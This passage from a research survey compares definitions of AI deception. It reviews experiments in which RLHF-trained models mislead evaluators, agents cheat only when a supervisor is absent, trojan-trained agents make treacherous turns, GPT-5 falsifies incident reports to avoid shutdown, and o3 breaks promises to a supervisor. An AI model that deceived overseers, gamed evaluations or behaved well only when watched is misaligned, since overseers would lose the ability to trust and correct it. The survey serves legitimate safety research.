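Deceptive inflation covers only errors that make the agent look better than it is. An agent that made itself look less capable would raise the underestimate, and the theorem's two failures don't include that. The definition also assumes that an evaluator who saw everything would judge correctly. *RLHS* (2025) studies people who misjudge how an interaction will turn out for them. It argues that the analysis of partial observability stops when the interaction ends, although much of the harm may come later, when the user acts on what the system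 said.

### Experiments with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, which are small and old by present standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The 35 people recruited to evaluate the answers had three minutes for each one. The 10 students with programming experience who evaluated the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

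For the questions, they used one reward model trained on judgements of similar answers and another trained on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
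|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs than on the untrained model's, so lack of effort does not explain their mistakes.

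Wen and colleagues presented this as the effect of a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025, examined the code and disagreed. In the question-answering task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could not identify the right answer. The language model received only the start of the passage, and Chandna and colleagues estimated that this was too little to determine the answer in nearly nine cases out of ten. The model could not learn to be right more often, so persuasion was the main way left to increase its reward.

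Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose above 70 per cent, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. So cutting the passages explains why the original model did not improve, but may not fully explain why it became misleading. They repeated only one of the three training set-ups and did not rerun the study with human evaluators.

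Wen and colleagues replied that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates evaluators who have no time to check a long text, and that many training systems cut long inputs short. This defence is stronger for the reward model than for the language model. In Lang and colleagues' theory, only the evaluator's view is limited. The agent sees everything, so it could do the task well but learns to look good instead, whereas a language model that cannot see the answer does not have that choice.

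The human results still show that training on uninformed feedback can make wrong answers more persuasive, but they are weak evidence that RLHF usually does so. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that unclear concepts, fragile datasets and weak experimental designs lead researchers studying deception and related failures to read too much into what models do.

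### Paying a monitor to find deception

Recent work has also tried to remove the incentive without modelling what evaluators believe. Li and colleagues argue that such belief models do not extend to agents that act and write freely, because someone would have to specify the possible beliefs in advance. They add a monitor, a second language model that reads the full record and tries to expose deception. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's claims against the record. When the verifier confirms a claim, the monitor gains reward and the agent loses reward. The agent and monitor both keep training, so the monitor can adapt as the agent changes.

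They prove that with a perfect verifier, an honest policy earns the most reward if the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds the evaluation error that policy gains. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5, discarding errors gains 1.5 points of evaluation error and hides a failure in half of all runs. Their condition therefore requires a penalty of more than 3 points per hidden failure. This is slightly stricter than necessary, since a penalty of just over 2 would already make logging errors the more rewarding policy.

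Li and colleagues tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in role-playing, web search and online shopping tasks. It reduced deception in the role-playing task by 26.0 per cent more than the best competing method. In the other two tasks, it raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3 and 39.8 per cent over the best competing methods. The gains remained when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent.

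The guarantee depends on the verifier recognising deception when the monitor points it out. Lang and colleagues define deception in terms of the true return and the evaluator's belief. Li and colleagues avoid specifying either by letting a language model decide what counts as deceptive. Their theorem still holds if the verifier makes some scoring errors, but it does not define the correct score in a disputed case.

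## Agents that behave differently when an overseer can respond

An agent trained on people's approval can learn to hide its failures without representing the people who might notice them. Safety researchers also worry about an agent that behaves well only while someone can correct it, since it could pass every test and then act differently in use. Such an agent seems to need some model of its overseer, the person or program that can reward, correct or stop it. Definitions differ on how detailed that model must be, and in some experiments the agent has had none.

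### Good behaviour as a means to another goal

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called this problem deceptive alignment. They consider a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. Training selects for high scores without inspecting the model's objective, so that objective may differ from the training objective. A deceptively aligned model pursues the training objective only as a means to its own, because training would modify the model if it scored poorly.

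Their example is a robot in a 3 × 3 grid that runs for five episodes. Training lasts for the first two episodes and rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If it goes to B during training, its objective is changed and it goes to A from then on. The robot therefore reaches B three times if it goes to A in both training episodes, but only once if it goes to B in the first episode.

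This strategy makes sense only if the robot's objective extends beyond the current episode. Suppose the robot discounts later visits to B by a factor γ. Going to B at once is worth 1, and waiting is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, which exceeds 1 only if γ is above about 0.68. A robot whose objective covered only the current episode would go straight to B, and training would correct it.

Hubinger and colleagues give two further conditions. The model must represent both the training objective and the fact that training selects for it, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. That expectation can be wrong, so a model may be deceptively aligned even if the threat never ends.

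In a footnote, they add that the model doesn't need to know that a trainer exists. It only needs to represent the pressure it is under, for example that visiting B leads to a change that ends such visits. They think that even a fairly simple model could in principle learn this like any other regularity in its environment. It is less likely to learn by trial and error that the pressure will stop, so it would have to infer this or start with some expectation that training ends. Their definition therefore requires the model to represent consequences, but not anyone's beliefs.

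### Deceptive but not deceptively aligned

Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Unlike Carson's definition, it doesn't require the attempt to succeed. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for such behaviour, adapted the definition partly from Ward and colleagues but replaced intention with the pursuit of an outcome, which it considers nearly identical in theory and easier to establish in practice.

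Deception is more strategic the more consistent and better planned it is. Apollo Research counts GPT-4's lie to a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit, told to get past a CAPTCHA, as strategic deception. It doesn't count a compulsive liar who tells many people unrelated lies, or a language model that flatters users only because its training data contained flattery.

An AI can deceive strategically without being deceptively aligned. In an example from the essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, developers give an agent a bank account and reward it whenever the balance rises. The agent learns to send emails full of deliberate lies that trick strangers into wiring it money. But it may not know that it is an AI in training, and it has no other objective to protect, because raising the balance is what its training rewards.

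Apollo Research calls an AI deceptively aligned if it has goals its designers did not intend and uses strategic deception to achieve them. This definition is broader than Hubinger and colleagues', because the AI may deceive a user, and may do so about its own abilities. Because the definition also depends on what the designers intended, an AI that runs scams is not deceptively aligned if its company told it to make money by any means. If the company wanted only honest earnings, the same AI would seem to meet Apollo Research's definition, though still not Hubinger and colleagues'.

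Behaviour alone may not reveal deceptive alignment, because under Apollo Research's definition a deceptively aligned AI could always behave well if its designers would certainly catch it otherwise. Apollo Research therefore recommends studying how a model developed, including earlier saved versions, as well as testing the finished model. It also counts it as evidence against deceptive alignment if a model stops deceiving people when instructed to be honest. If the model stops only when it notices signs of oversight, that is the behaviour expected under the definition.

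### A supervisor who is sometimes absent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is supervising it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A shortcut crosses a yellow tile that the designers want the agent to avoid. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile when the supervisor is present, but there is no penalty when the supervisor is absent.

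If the shortcut saves k steps, an agent that takes it gains k points when the supervisor is absent and loses 30 − k points when the supervisor is present. The agent therefore earns the most reward by taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to do this. An agent that couldn't detect the supervisor would gain k − 15 points from the shortcut on average. This is negative because the shortcut saves fewer than 15 steps, so that agent would always take the longer route.

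Leike and colleagues suggest penalising the agent according to the mutual information between its actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The cheating agent's route shows exactly whether the supervisor is there, which is 1 bit of information. An agent that always takes the same route scores 0. They also suggest random inspections, which would give the agent a constant reason to behave as if someone were watching.

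The "supervisor" in this environment is only a random variable and a marker on the screen, so it has no beliefs for the agent to model or manipulate. The agent still resembles the diesel cars that Leike and colleagues cite, which ran differently when they detected an emissions test. A tester who saw only the supervised episodes would wrongly conclude that the agent always takes the long route.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) describes a supervisor that predicts an agent's behaviour by running its policy in a simulation before the agent can act in a real setting. If the agent exploits a loophole in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real episode and the agent loses 3 points. Agents trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the loophole in both settings, so the supervisor kept catching them. The paper also describes a more successful strategy of exploiting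 the loophole only in the real setting. This fools the supervisor without requiring the agent to represent the supervisor's prediction. A learning algorithm that compares the total rewards of whole policies will favour this one because its total is higher.

### Waiting for a better weapon

Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates with people until they can no longer stop it. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong described a toy version based on a Zelda video game, and in 2018 Michaël Trazzi programmed it as a gridworld.

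Trazzi's agent earns 1 point for each heart it collects. It can get a heart by putting a crystal in a hole for a shopkeeper, or by killing the shopkeeper and running the shop's heart machine. Each episode lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, the agent has a weak bow whose arrows kill the shopkeeper with probability 0.5, and it loses 10 points for each miss. After that it receives a bow that always kills. The map resets after each heart, so every stolen heart requires another killing. With the weak bow, the agent would miss once on average before each killing, and so lose 10 points for a heart worth 1.

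After 2,000 episodes of Q-learning, the agent delivered crystals in the first half of each episode and killed the shopkeeper in the second. Trazzi acknowledged that the agent had neither modelled the supervisor nor concealed its intentions. It could see which bow it had and had learned a different behaviour for each.

Readers objected, and Trazzi agreed, that this was not a real treacherous turn, because the agent had killed the shopkeeper many times during training and anyone watching would have had plenty of warning. In a real treacherous turn, the agent would predict that treachery would benefit it before ever trying it. One reader suggested imagining that the first 1,999 episodes took place in the agent's mind. The agent would then need to simulate the shopkeeper's penalties internally, which would require a model of how its overseer responds.

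Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed Trazzi's result but found that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves and failed if, for example, they changed its starting position. They then randomised the layout and trained neural networks with a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. These agents learned to deliver crystals and then stopped exploring, so they never discovered that killing the shopkeeper would earn more.

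Ashcraft and colleagues could produce the behaviour only by training the agent for it directly. They borrowed a method from trojan attacks, which give a neural network a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The trigger was the strong bow. In four copies of the game the agent never had the bow and earned reward only for crystals. In four others it had the bow from the start and earned reward only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. They trained another agent to imitate a hand-written program. The table shows how many times in 100 episodes each agent showed the behaviour it was trained for.

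| Training | No strong bow | Strong bow from the start | Strong bow arrives during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan method | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Trojan method, using only layouts where treachery pays more | 100 | 97 | 75 |
| Imitation | 100 | 98 | 89 |

The trojan-trained agents usually changed their behaviour when the bow arrived partway through, although it had never done so in training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers the same research, also concludes that such behaviour is easy to embed by poisoning the training data or by imitation. So a network can have both behaviours and switch between them, but these experiments don't show that a network would develop them when its designers reward only good behaviour.

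The distinction is less clear in the absent-supervisor environment. Ashcraft and colleagues trained agents there that cheated only when unsupervised, with perfect accuracy, and they classify this behavior too as a trojan, not a true treacherous turn. Yet they produced it just by having the supervisor present half the time, as in Leike and colleagues' original design. Since the training is essentially the same, whether the result is a trojan or an unintended failure seems to depend on what the designers wanted.

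### Deception without theory of mind

Heather Roff discusses such agents in *AI Deception*, an IEEE Spectrum article with the same title as the survey discussed earlier. Roff accepts that intent requires theory of mind, meaning that an agent has some understanding of itself and can reason about what others want, intend and may do. If deception requires intent, an AI without theory of mind cannot deceive, and the intent must belong to a person using it as a tool. But Roff points out that agents can learn to hide resources or send false information without understanding what deception is. For example, a badly specified tax assistant might learn to leave out income because this lowers the tax owed. If deception doesn't require intent, existing agents can deceive in many ways.

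Alon and colleagues' definition is stricter, because the deceiver must knowingly install a false belief, which their agents do by simulating the victim. A defender of this requirement could say that without it, deception is hard to distinguish from any other output that happens to mislead, such as the time shown on a stopped clock. Roff's tax assistant differs from the clock because training favoured the omission for its effect on the tax bill. But the assistant might make the same omission even if nobody read the return, as long as a program calculated the bill from it.

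Whether an agent had a model of the person it misled makes little difference to that person, but it matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. Trazzi's agent failed when it was given a new starting position, whereas Alon and colleagues' sender adapted its bluff to a receiver that was checking for bluffs. An agent that models its overseer may be able to deceive a new one on the first attempt. The counterfactual test of intention doesn't distinguish agents that have such a model from agents that don't, because an agent without one can pass the test if it is allowed to retrain.

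It may be more useful to ask which changes in the situation would alter the agent's behaviour.

| What the behaviour depends on | Example | A change that should alter it |
|---|---|---|
| A sign that usually accompanies oversight | The agent in the absent-supervisor grid | Showing the sign when nobody will punish the agent |
| What the agent expects its actions to lead to | Hubinger and colleagues' robot | Convincing the robot that training will never stop |
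| What the agent thinks the overseer knows | A liar who first finds out what the listener has heard | Telling the liar that the listener has seen the evidence |

### Lying to a human and to an AI

In a 2026 experiment, OpenAI's language model GPT-5 lied more often to an AI overseer than to a human one. It played Alex, an AI team leader at a fictional analytics firm. Alex's long-term goal was to keep its team and the company running successfully. Alex had wrongly cleared a warning, which led to a failure, and had to report to the overseer investigating it. Only Alex had the record that revealed its mistake. The prompt made clear that admitting the mistake could lead the firm to shut Alex down or reduce its role, and that the overseer would accept the report without checking it.

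In some versions, a senior director told Alex about the investigation. The director would not read the report and had no part in the decision. Another language model judged whether each report was deceptive, after the experimenter had checked a sample by hand.

| Overseer | Director | Deceptive reports |
|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 56% |
| AI | None | 94% |
| AI | Human | 58% |
| AI | AI | 90% |

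Each version with a director had 50 runs. The difference between a human and an AI director was 32 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 16 to 48, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A second scenario, in which Alex could exaggerate its team's performance, showed a similar pattern.

The kind of lie also differed by overseer. With a human overseer, Alex left out its mistake or said the delivery had happened automatically. With an AI overseer, about half of the deceptive reports went further, for instance by inventing a review. This comparison rests on only about 20 transcripts for each type of overseer. The main result also comes from a single model. Claude 4.0 lied in nearly every run, whoever the overseer was, and newer models recognised the scenario as a test too often to give a clear result.

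GPT-5 evidently responded to whether a human was involved, but this doesn't show that it worked out what the overseer would believe. Both overseers had the same information and the same power over Alex, and neither would check the report. A model that considered only whether its lie would succeed should have lied to both equally often. The director's effect is even harder to explain by the lie's chance of success, because the director never saw the report.

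The word "human" may simply be a cue that makes honest answers more likely, perhaps because most honesty training involves human users. The experimenter guesses that GPT-5 keeps track of whom it is ultimately lying to, which would require some model of the people involved but not of their beliefs. GPT-5 may also have discounted the assurance that nobody would check, and assumed that a human would be harder to fool.

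### Separating a model of the overseer from a cue

A better test would vary what the overseer knows separately from whether it is human. In half of the runs with each type of overseer, the overseer would already have the record of Alex's mistake. If GPT-5 responds only to the word "human", the record should make no difference to how often it lies. If it models what the overseer knows, it should lie less to an overseer who has the record, whether human or AI.

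Stating that the overseer has the record could itself prompt the model to be honest. To check for this, some prompts could add that the overseer received the file but could not open it. The model would then go back to lying if its honesty depends on what the overseer knows, but stay honest if it reacts to any mention of the file.

Shkolnikov's experiment with the trading system came close to this test, since both models tended more towards concealment when the manager did not already know about the tip. *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* reports a related control. GPT-5 had to report its team's performance, which was actually 71.3 per cent, before a budget decision that depended on reaching 90 per cent. It inflated the figure in about 64 per cent of runs when the team stood to lose its entire $3 million budget, and in about 20 per cent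 when the team stood to gain $3 million. It never inflated the figure when nothing suggested that doing so would affect the decision. GPT-5 was therefore responding to the lie's possible effect on the budget, but it could do this without considering what the reader already knew.

Another problem with any test that relies on a prompt is that the model may not treat the scenario as real. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its behaviour would be graded in 48 per cent of samples, and recognised a test of its alignment in 14 per cent. Within individual scenarios, however, this recognition was not consistently related to whether it deceived. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that larger and newer models found most of the scenarios in MASK, a dataset for measuring whether models lie, quite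 unconvincing. It is unclear whether a model in such a scenario is deceiving anyone or role-playing; GPT-5, for example, might have treated Alex as a character in a story.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid this problem by changing what the model believes before the test begins. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents describe an automated grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then receive the same prompt, and the researchers measure

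gap = P(deceives | grader rewards completion) − P(deceives | grader rewards honesty)

The documents give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because, in earlier trials, models that learned one authority's preference tended to attribute it to other authorities too.

In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needs to finish its coding task. Højmark and colleagues tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training.

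| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. But this doesn't explain why the gap was so much larger for the late version.

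A cue in the prompt cannot explain the gap either, because the prompts were identical. The late version acted on what it had learned about the grader's preferences, which is close to the knowledge of training that Hubinger and colleagues require. But the supervisor it deceived was not the grader. The experiment didn't vary what the supervisor could find out, so the model may have broken its promise without considering whether the supervisor would notice. The same method could test this if the documents described what the supervisor can see.

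## One game judged by each definition

The war game has two players, a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this move and then decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

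The signaller's policy is to always defend, and the target attacks only signallers that retreat. Ward et al. and Sahbane et al. judged this policy by the causal definition. The other verdicts below come from new calculations that apply each published definition to the same game.

Some definitions depend on what the target concludes from a defence, so it helps to compare two targets. A policy-aware target knows the signaller's policy and applies Bayes' rule, so a defence leaves its probability that the signaller is strong at 0.9. A trusting target takes every defence as proof of strength and every retreat as proof of weakness, so a defence raises its probability from 0.9 to 1. The trusting target is the ε = 0 case of the naive listener that Abdulhai and colleagues used in 2025, which assumes that whatever the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, a defence would raise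 the probability to about 0.988.

### What the target believes and loses

A weak signaller that defends deceives either target under the causal definition. Belief is inferred from behaviour under this definition, and both targets hold off, so it doesn't matter whether the target's probability is 0.9 or 1.

The listener's regret, a measure Abdulhai and colleagues proposed in 2024, is zero because the target would have held off based on its prior belief alone, and it still holds off after the defence. Either way, it earns 0 against a weak signaller and 1 against a strong one.

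The target would always choose correctly against an honest signaller, earning 1.0 on average. It earns only 0.9 against a signaller that always defends, and the entire loss of 0.1 comes from the one game in ten where the signaller is weak.

The zero regret also depends on how likely the signaller is to be strong. If that probability were only 0.4, the target would attack based on its prior belief. A trusting target that saw a defence would hold off instead, losing 1 against a weak signaller and gaining 1 against a strong one. The average regret would then be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, even though the signaller's behaviour is unchanged.

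The definitions of goal-hiding also fit the war game, because the two types have different payoffs and the target does not know which payoffs the signaller has. Before the signaller moves, the target's uncertainty in bits is

H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

Honest play would reduce this to 0. If the signaller always defends, a target that knows the policy stays at 0.47, so concealment is complete by the entropy measure that Liu and colleagues use. A trusting target ends with no uncertainty, so by the same measure the bluff hides nothing, even when the signaller is weak and the target is certain it is strong.

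Masters and Sardina's test avoids this mistake because it checks whether the truth is the most probable option. When a weak signaller defends, the wrong type's probability exceeds the right one's by 0.8 for a policy-aware target and by 1 for a trusting target, so the defence counts as deceptive in both cases. But the gap was already 0.8 before the signaller acted.

### Misalignment and inflation

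To measure belief misalignment, we score strength as 1 and weakness as 0. When a weak signaller defends, a trusting target's error rises from 0.9 to 1, which gives a misalignment of 0.1. A policy-aware target's error stays at 0.9, so the misalignment is 0.

When a strong signaller defends, the trusting target's error falls from 0.1 to 0, a misalignment of −0.1. The average misalignment over both types is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08. An auditor who looked only at this average would conclude that always defending keeps trusting targets well informed. That conclusion depends on using absolute errors, which are lower on average when a listener rounds a probability of 0.9 up to certainty. With squared errors, the average would rise from 0.09 to 0.10, and the trusting target would be slightly worse informed than before.

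The definition of deceptive inflation compares apparent strength with actual strength. Actual strength averages 0.9 under every policy, because the signaller's type is drawn at random. The reference policy is honest play.

A trusting target scores every defending signaller as 1, so average apparent strength rises from 0.9 under honest play to 1.0, and the average overestimate rises from 0 to 0.1. Because both increase, the policy shows deceptive inflation.

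A policy-aware target scores every defending signaller at 0.9, which overestimates the weak ones by 0.9 and underestimates the strong ones by 0.1. Weighted by how often each type occurs, each error averages 0.09, so the two cancel. Average apparent strength is 0.9, the same as under honest play, so there is no deceptive inflation, even though the average overestimate has risen from 0 to 0.09. This is an instance of Lang and colleagues' result that an evaluator who knows the policy judges its average return correctly.

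### Two definitions from signalling theory

Sobel compares a message with the other messages the signaller could have sent. A target that attacks after a retreat must think the signaller is at least as likely to be weak as strong. A weak signaller could therefore have raised the target's probability that it is weak from 0.1 to at least 0.5 by retreating, so defending is deceptive. This is also true for the policy-aware target. Sobel's definition allows a signaller to deceive a receiver whose beliefs are entirely rational.

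The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that covers animals as well as people, which Fallis and Lewis describe in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures benefit and expense against what each would have earned if the receiver had known the truth. A weak signaller that defends earns 2, but would have earned at most 1 if the target had known the truth, and the target earns 0 instead of 1. The signal is deceptive when the target is trusting, because it also shifts the target's probabilities away from the truth. It does not change a policy-aware target's probabilities, so in that case it is not misleading.

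The table gives the verdicts on a weak signaller that defends.

| Definition | Policy-aware target | Trusting target |
|---|---|---|
| Causal definition | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Regret against the prior belief | 0 | 0 |
| Loss compared with honest play | 1 (0.1 on average) | 1 (0.1 on average) |
| Remaining uncertainty | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| Masters and Sardina | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Belief misalignment | 0 | 0.1 |
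| Deceptive inflation (policy as a whole) | No | Yes |
| Sobel | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Skyrms | Not deceptive | Deceptive |

### A signaller that can stay silent

The signaller now has a third option, silence, in which it stays out of sight and the target sees nothing. A silent signaller still earns 2 if the target holds off, but it doesn't earn the extra point for suiting its type. In this example, strong signallers defend as before and weak ones stay silent. The trusting target draws no conclusion from silence, so it keeps its probability at 0.9 and holds off.

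A weak signaller earns 2 points by staying silent, the same as by bluffing. Retreating would earn it 1, or 3 if the target were certain never to attack, so it stays silent to prevent an attack. The causal definition therefore gives the same verdict as before, and the target still loses as much compared with honest play. Sobel's definition also gives the same verdict, because retreating would still have brought the target closer to the truth.

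Belief misalignment for the weak signaller falls from 0.1 to 0, and Skyrms's definition no longer counts the signaller as deceptive, because silence does not change the target's probabilities. The target's uncertainty about a weak signaller rises from 0 to 0.47 bits, so the entropy measure now detects concealment. Deceptive inflation is still present, since average apparent strength is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, compared with 0.9 under honest play, and the average overestimate is 0.09 instead of 0. Deceptive inflation and belief misalignment both measure the target's errors, but they give different results for silence because deceptive inflation compares it with honest play and belief misalignment compares it with the prior belief.

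This plan fails against a policy-aware target. If only weak signallers are silent, the target can infer from silence that the signaller is weak, and it attacks. The weak signaller then earns 0 and would do better to retreat.

Silence can still work against a policy-aware target if some strong signallers are silent for innocent reasons. Suppose that half of the strong signallers cannot show themselves. The probability that a silent signaller is strong is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, so the target holds off. Sobel mentions a similar case in games where senders can withhold information but cannot lie. If the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any information, partial disclosure may be the only equilibrium.

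The definitions disagree more in this version than anywhere else in the game. The target knows the policy, and a weak signaller's silence lowers the target's belief that the signaller is strong from 0.9 to 0.82, which is closer to the truth. Belief misalignment is −0.08, which counts as informing the target. But the target still acts as though the signaller were strong, and the signaller stayed silent because the target would act this way, so by the causal definition it has deceived the target.

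### The baseline

After a weak signaller defends, a policy-aware target gives the truth a probability of 0.1. This is no worse than its prior belief, but 0.9 lower than it would have been under honest play. Regret and belief misalignment use the prior as their baseline, so they detect no deception. Deceptive inflation and Sobel's definition instead use what the signaller could have done as the baseline. Masters and Sardina's test uses neither baseline.

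Even two definitions with the same baseline for belief can disagree. Fallis and Lewis imagine an animal species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, with equal probability. Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, which in effect means "terrestrial or amphibious". When an amphibious female sends it, the male's probability for the truth rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but so does his probability that she is terrestrial. By Skyrms's definition the signal is misleading, because his probability for a false state has risen. It is also deceptive, because she earns 10 instead of the 2 she would have earned if he had known the truth, and he earns 8 instead of 10. Belief misalignment adds up the errors in his beliefs about all three types. The total falls from 4/3 to 1, so by that measure she has informed him. Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal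 is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they argue that his ways of measuring whether a signal misleads and whether it benefits the sender make the definition too broad.

The prior belief is the easier baseline to defend when an auditor knows little about the signaller, because the auditor does not have to decide what the signaller should have done. But under this baseline, a signaller that profits from a false belief the target already holds does not count as deceptive. It does count as deceptive if the baseline is honest play, but that baseline assumes that the target could expect honesty. In the war game, honesty would move 0.1 points per game from the signaller to the target, and an opponent in a contest has no obvious claim to those points.

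### What the target knows about the policy

Liu and colleagues ask whether an observer is naive, aware that the agent may be deceiving it, or somewhere in between. In the war game, their formula can produce different observers, depending on what the target believes about the signaller's motives. If the target thinks each type cares only about the point it earns for the action that suits it, a weak signaller would give up 1 point by defending, so seeing a defence raises the target's probability that the signaller is strong from 0.9 to about 0.96. If the target also realises that a weak signaller wants to avoid attack, it sees that defending is the best choice for both types, and the probability stays at 0.9.

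A trusting target that plays often enough may become policy-aware. Belief misalignment would then fall from 0.1 to 0 and deceptive inflation would disappear, even though the signaller's policy stayed the same. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that belief misalignment can understate deception when a listener is sceptical. A developer who used either measure to compare agents could therefore rate one as more honest only because its audience was warier.

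The finding that always defending shows no deceptive inflation against a policy-aware target also depends on a strong assumption, that the target knows the signaller's policy even when the signaller switches to honest play. A target with fixed beliefs, like the evaluator in most of Lang and colleagues' analysis, might estimate strength at 0.9 for every signaller that defends and 0 for every one that retreats, whatever the policy. Its average estimate under honest play would then be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Always defending would raise that average to 0.9, so the policy would show deceptive inflation.

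Animal mimicry raises the same question about receivers that in effect know the policy. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis point out that the receiver of a mimic's signal correctly learns that it has met either the real thing or a mimic. Mimicry therefore doesn't seem to be deception on the traditional definition, although it is a standard example of animal deception. They respond with a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead the receiver.

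*Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives a numerical example in which a firefly enters an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3 and a predator with probability 1/6. Mates and predators both send the mating signal, and an empty area produces no signal. The signal raises the firefly's probability for a mate to 2/3 and for a predator to 1/3. If a predator is present, the signal has doubled the firefly's probability for the true state, but the firefly may still fly to its death because a mate remains twice as likely as a predator.

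Such a predator still seems to deceive fireflies after they have adapted to the odds. Fallis and Lewis make the same point about poker, where deception should be possible even if an opponent knows that the other player bluffs. If "deception" is to keep its ordinary use, this favours the definitions that still count the weak signaller as deceptive when the target knows its policy.

### Why the signaller defends

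Suppose a weak signaller also earns the extra point for defending, perhaps because it is guarding something it can't abandon. It still defends, and either target sees what it saw before. But if the target were certain never to attack, always defending would now earn an average of 3.0, compared with 2.9 for honest play, in which a weak signaller retreats. The signaller would defend anyway, so it does not defend to prevent an attack, and the causal definition no longer counts it as deceptive. The other verdicts in the table stay the same.

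Skyrms's definition requires a benefit to the sender instead of an intention. Fallis and Lewis defend this substitution by arguing that a benefit explains why a misleading signal is not an accident, since selection or some other mechanism reinforces signals that benefit the sender. The guarding signaller benefits from a trusting target's mistake, earning 3 instead of 1, but this doesn't explain its behaviour, because it would defend even without the benefit. Only the causal test for intention distinguishes a signaller that acts for the benefit from one that merely receives it.

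Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects to definitions like Skyrms's for a different reason. These definitions count some signals as deceptive even when a sender and receiver with partly different interests manage a communication channel together and neither exploits the other. Adding a condition about intention would not necessarily exclude such cases, because a cooperative sender usually also intends to influence the receiver's decision.

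## Bluffs, secrets and permitted strategy

A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand does much the same as the weak signaller who defends in the war game, and the other players accept this as part of poker. Most formal definitions of deception cover at least some bluffs, along with much haggling and some ways of keeping a secret. But an overseer has little reason to worry about an agent merely because it bluffs at cards, so identifying the deception that matters for safety requires more than a definition of deception.

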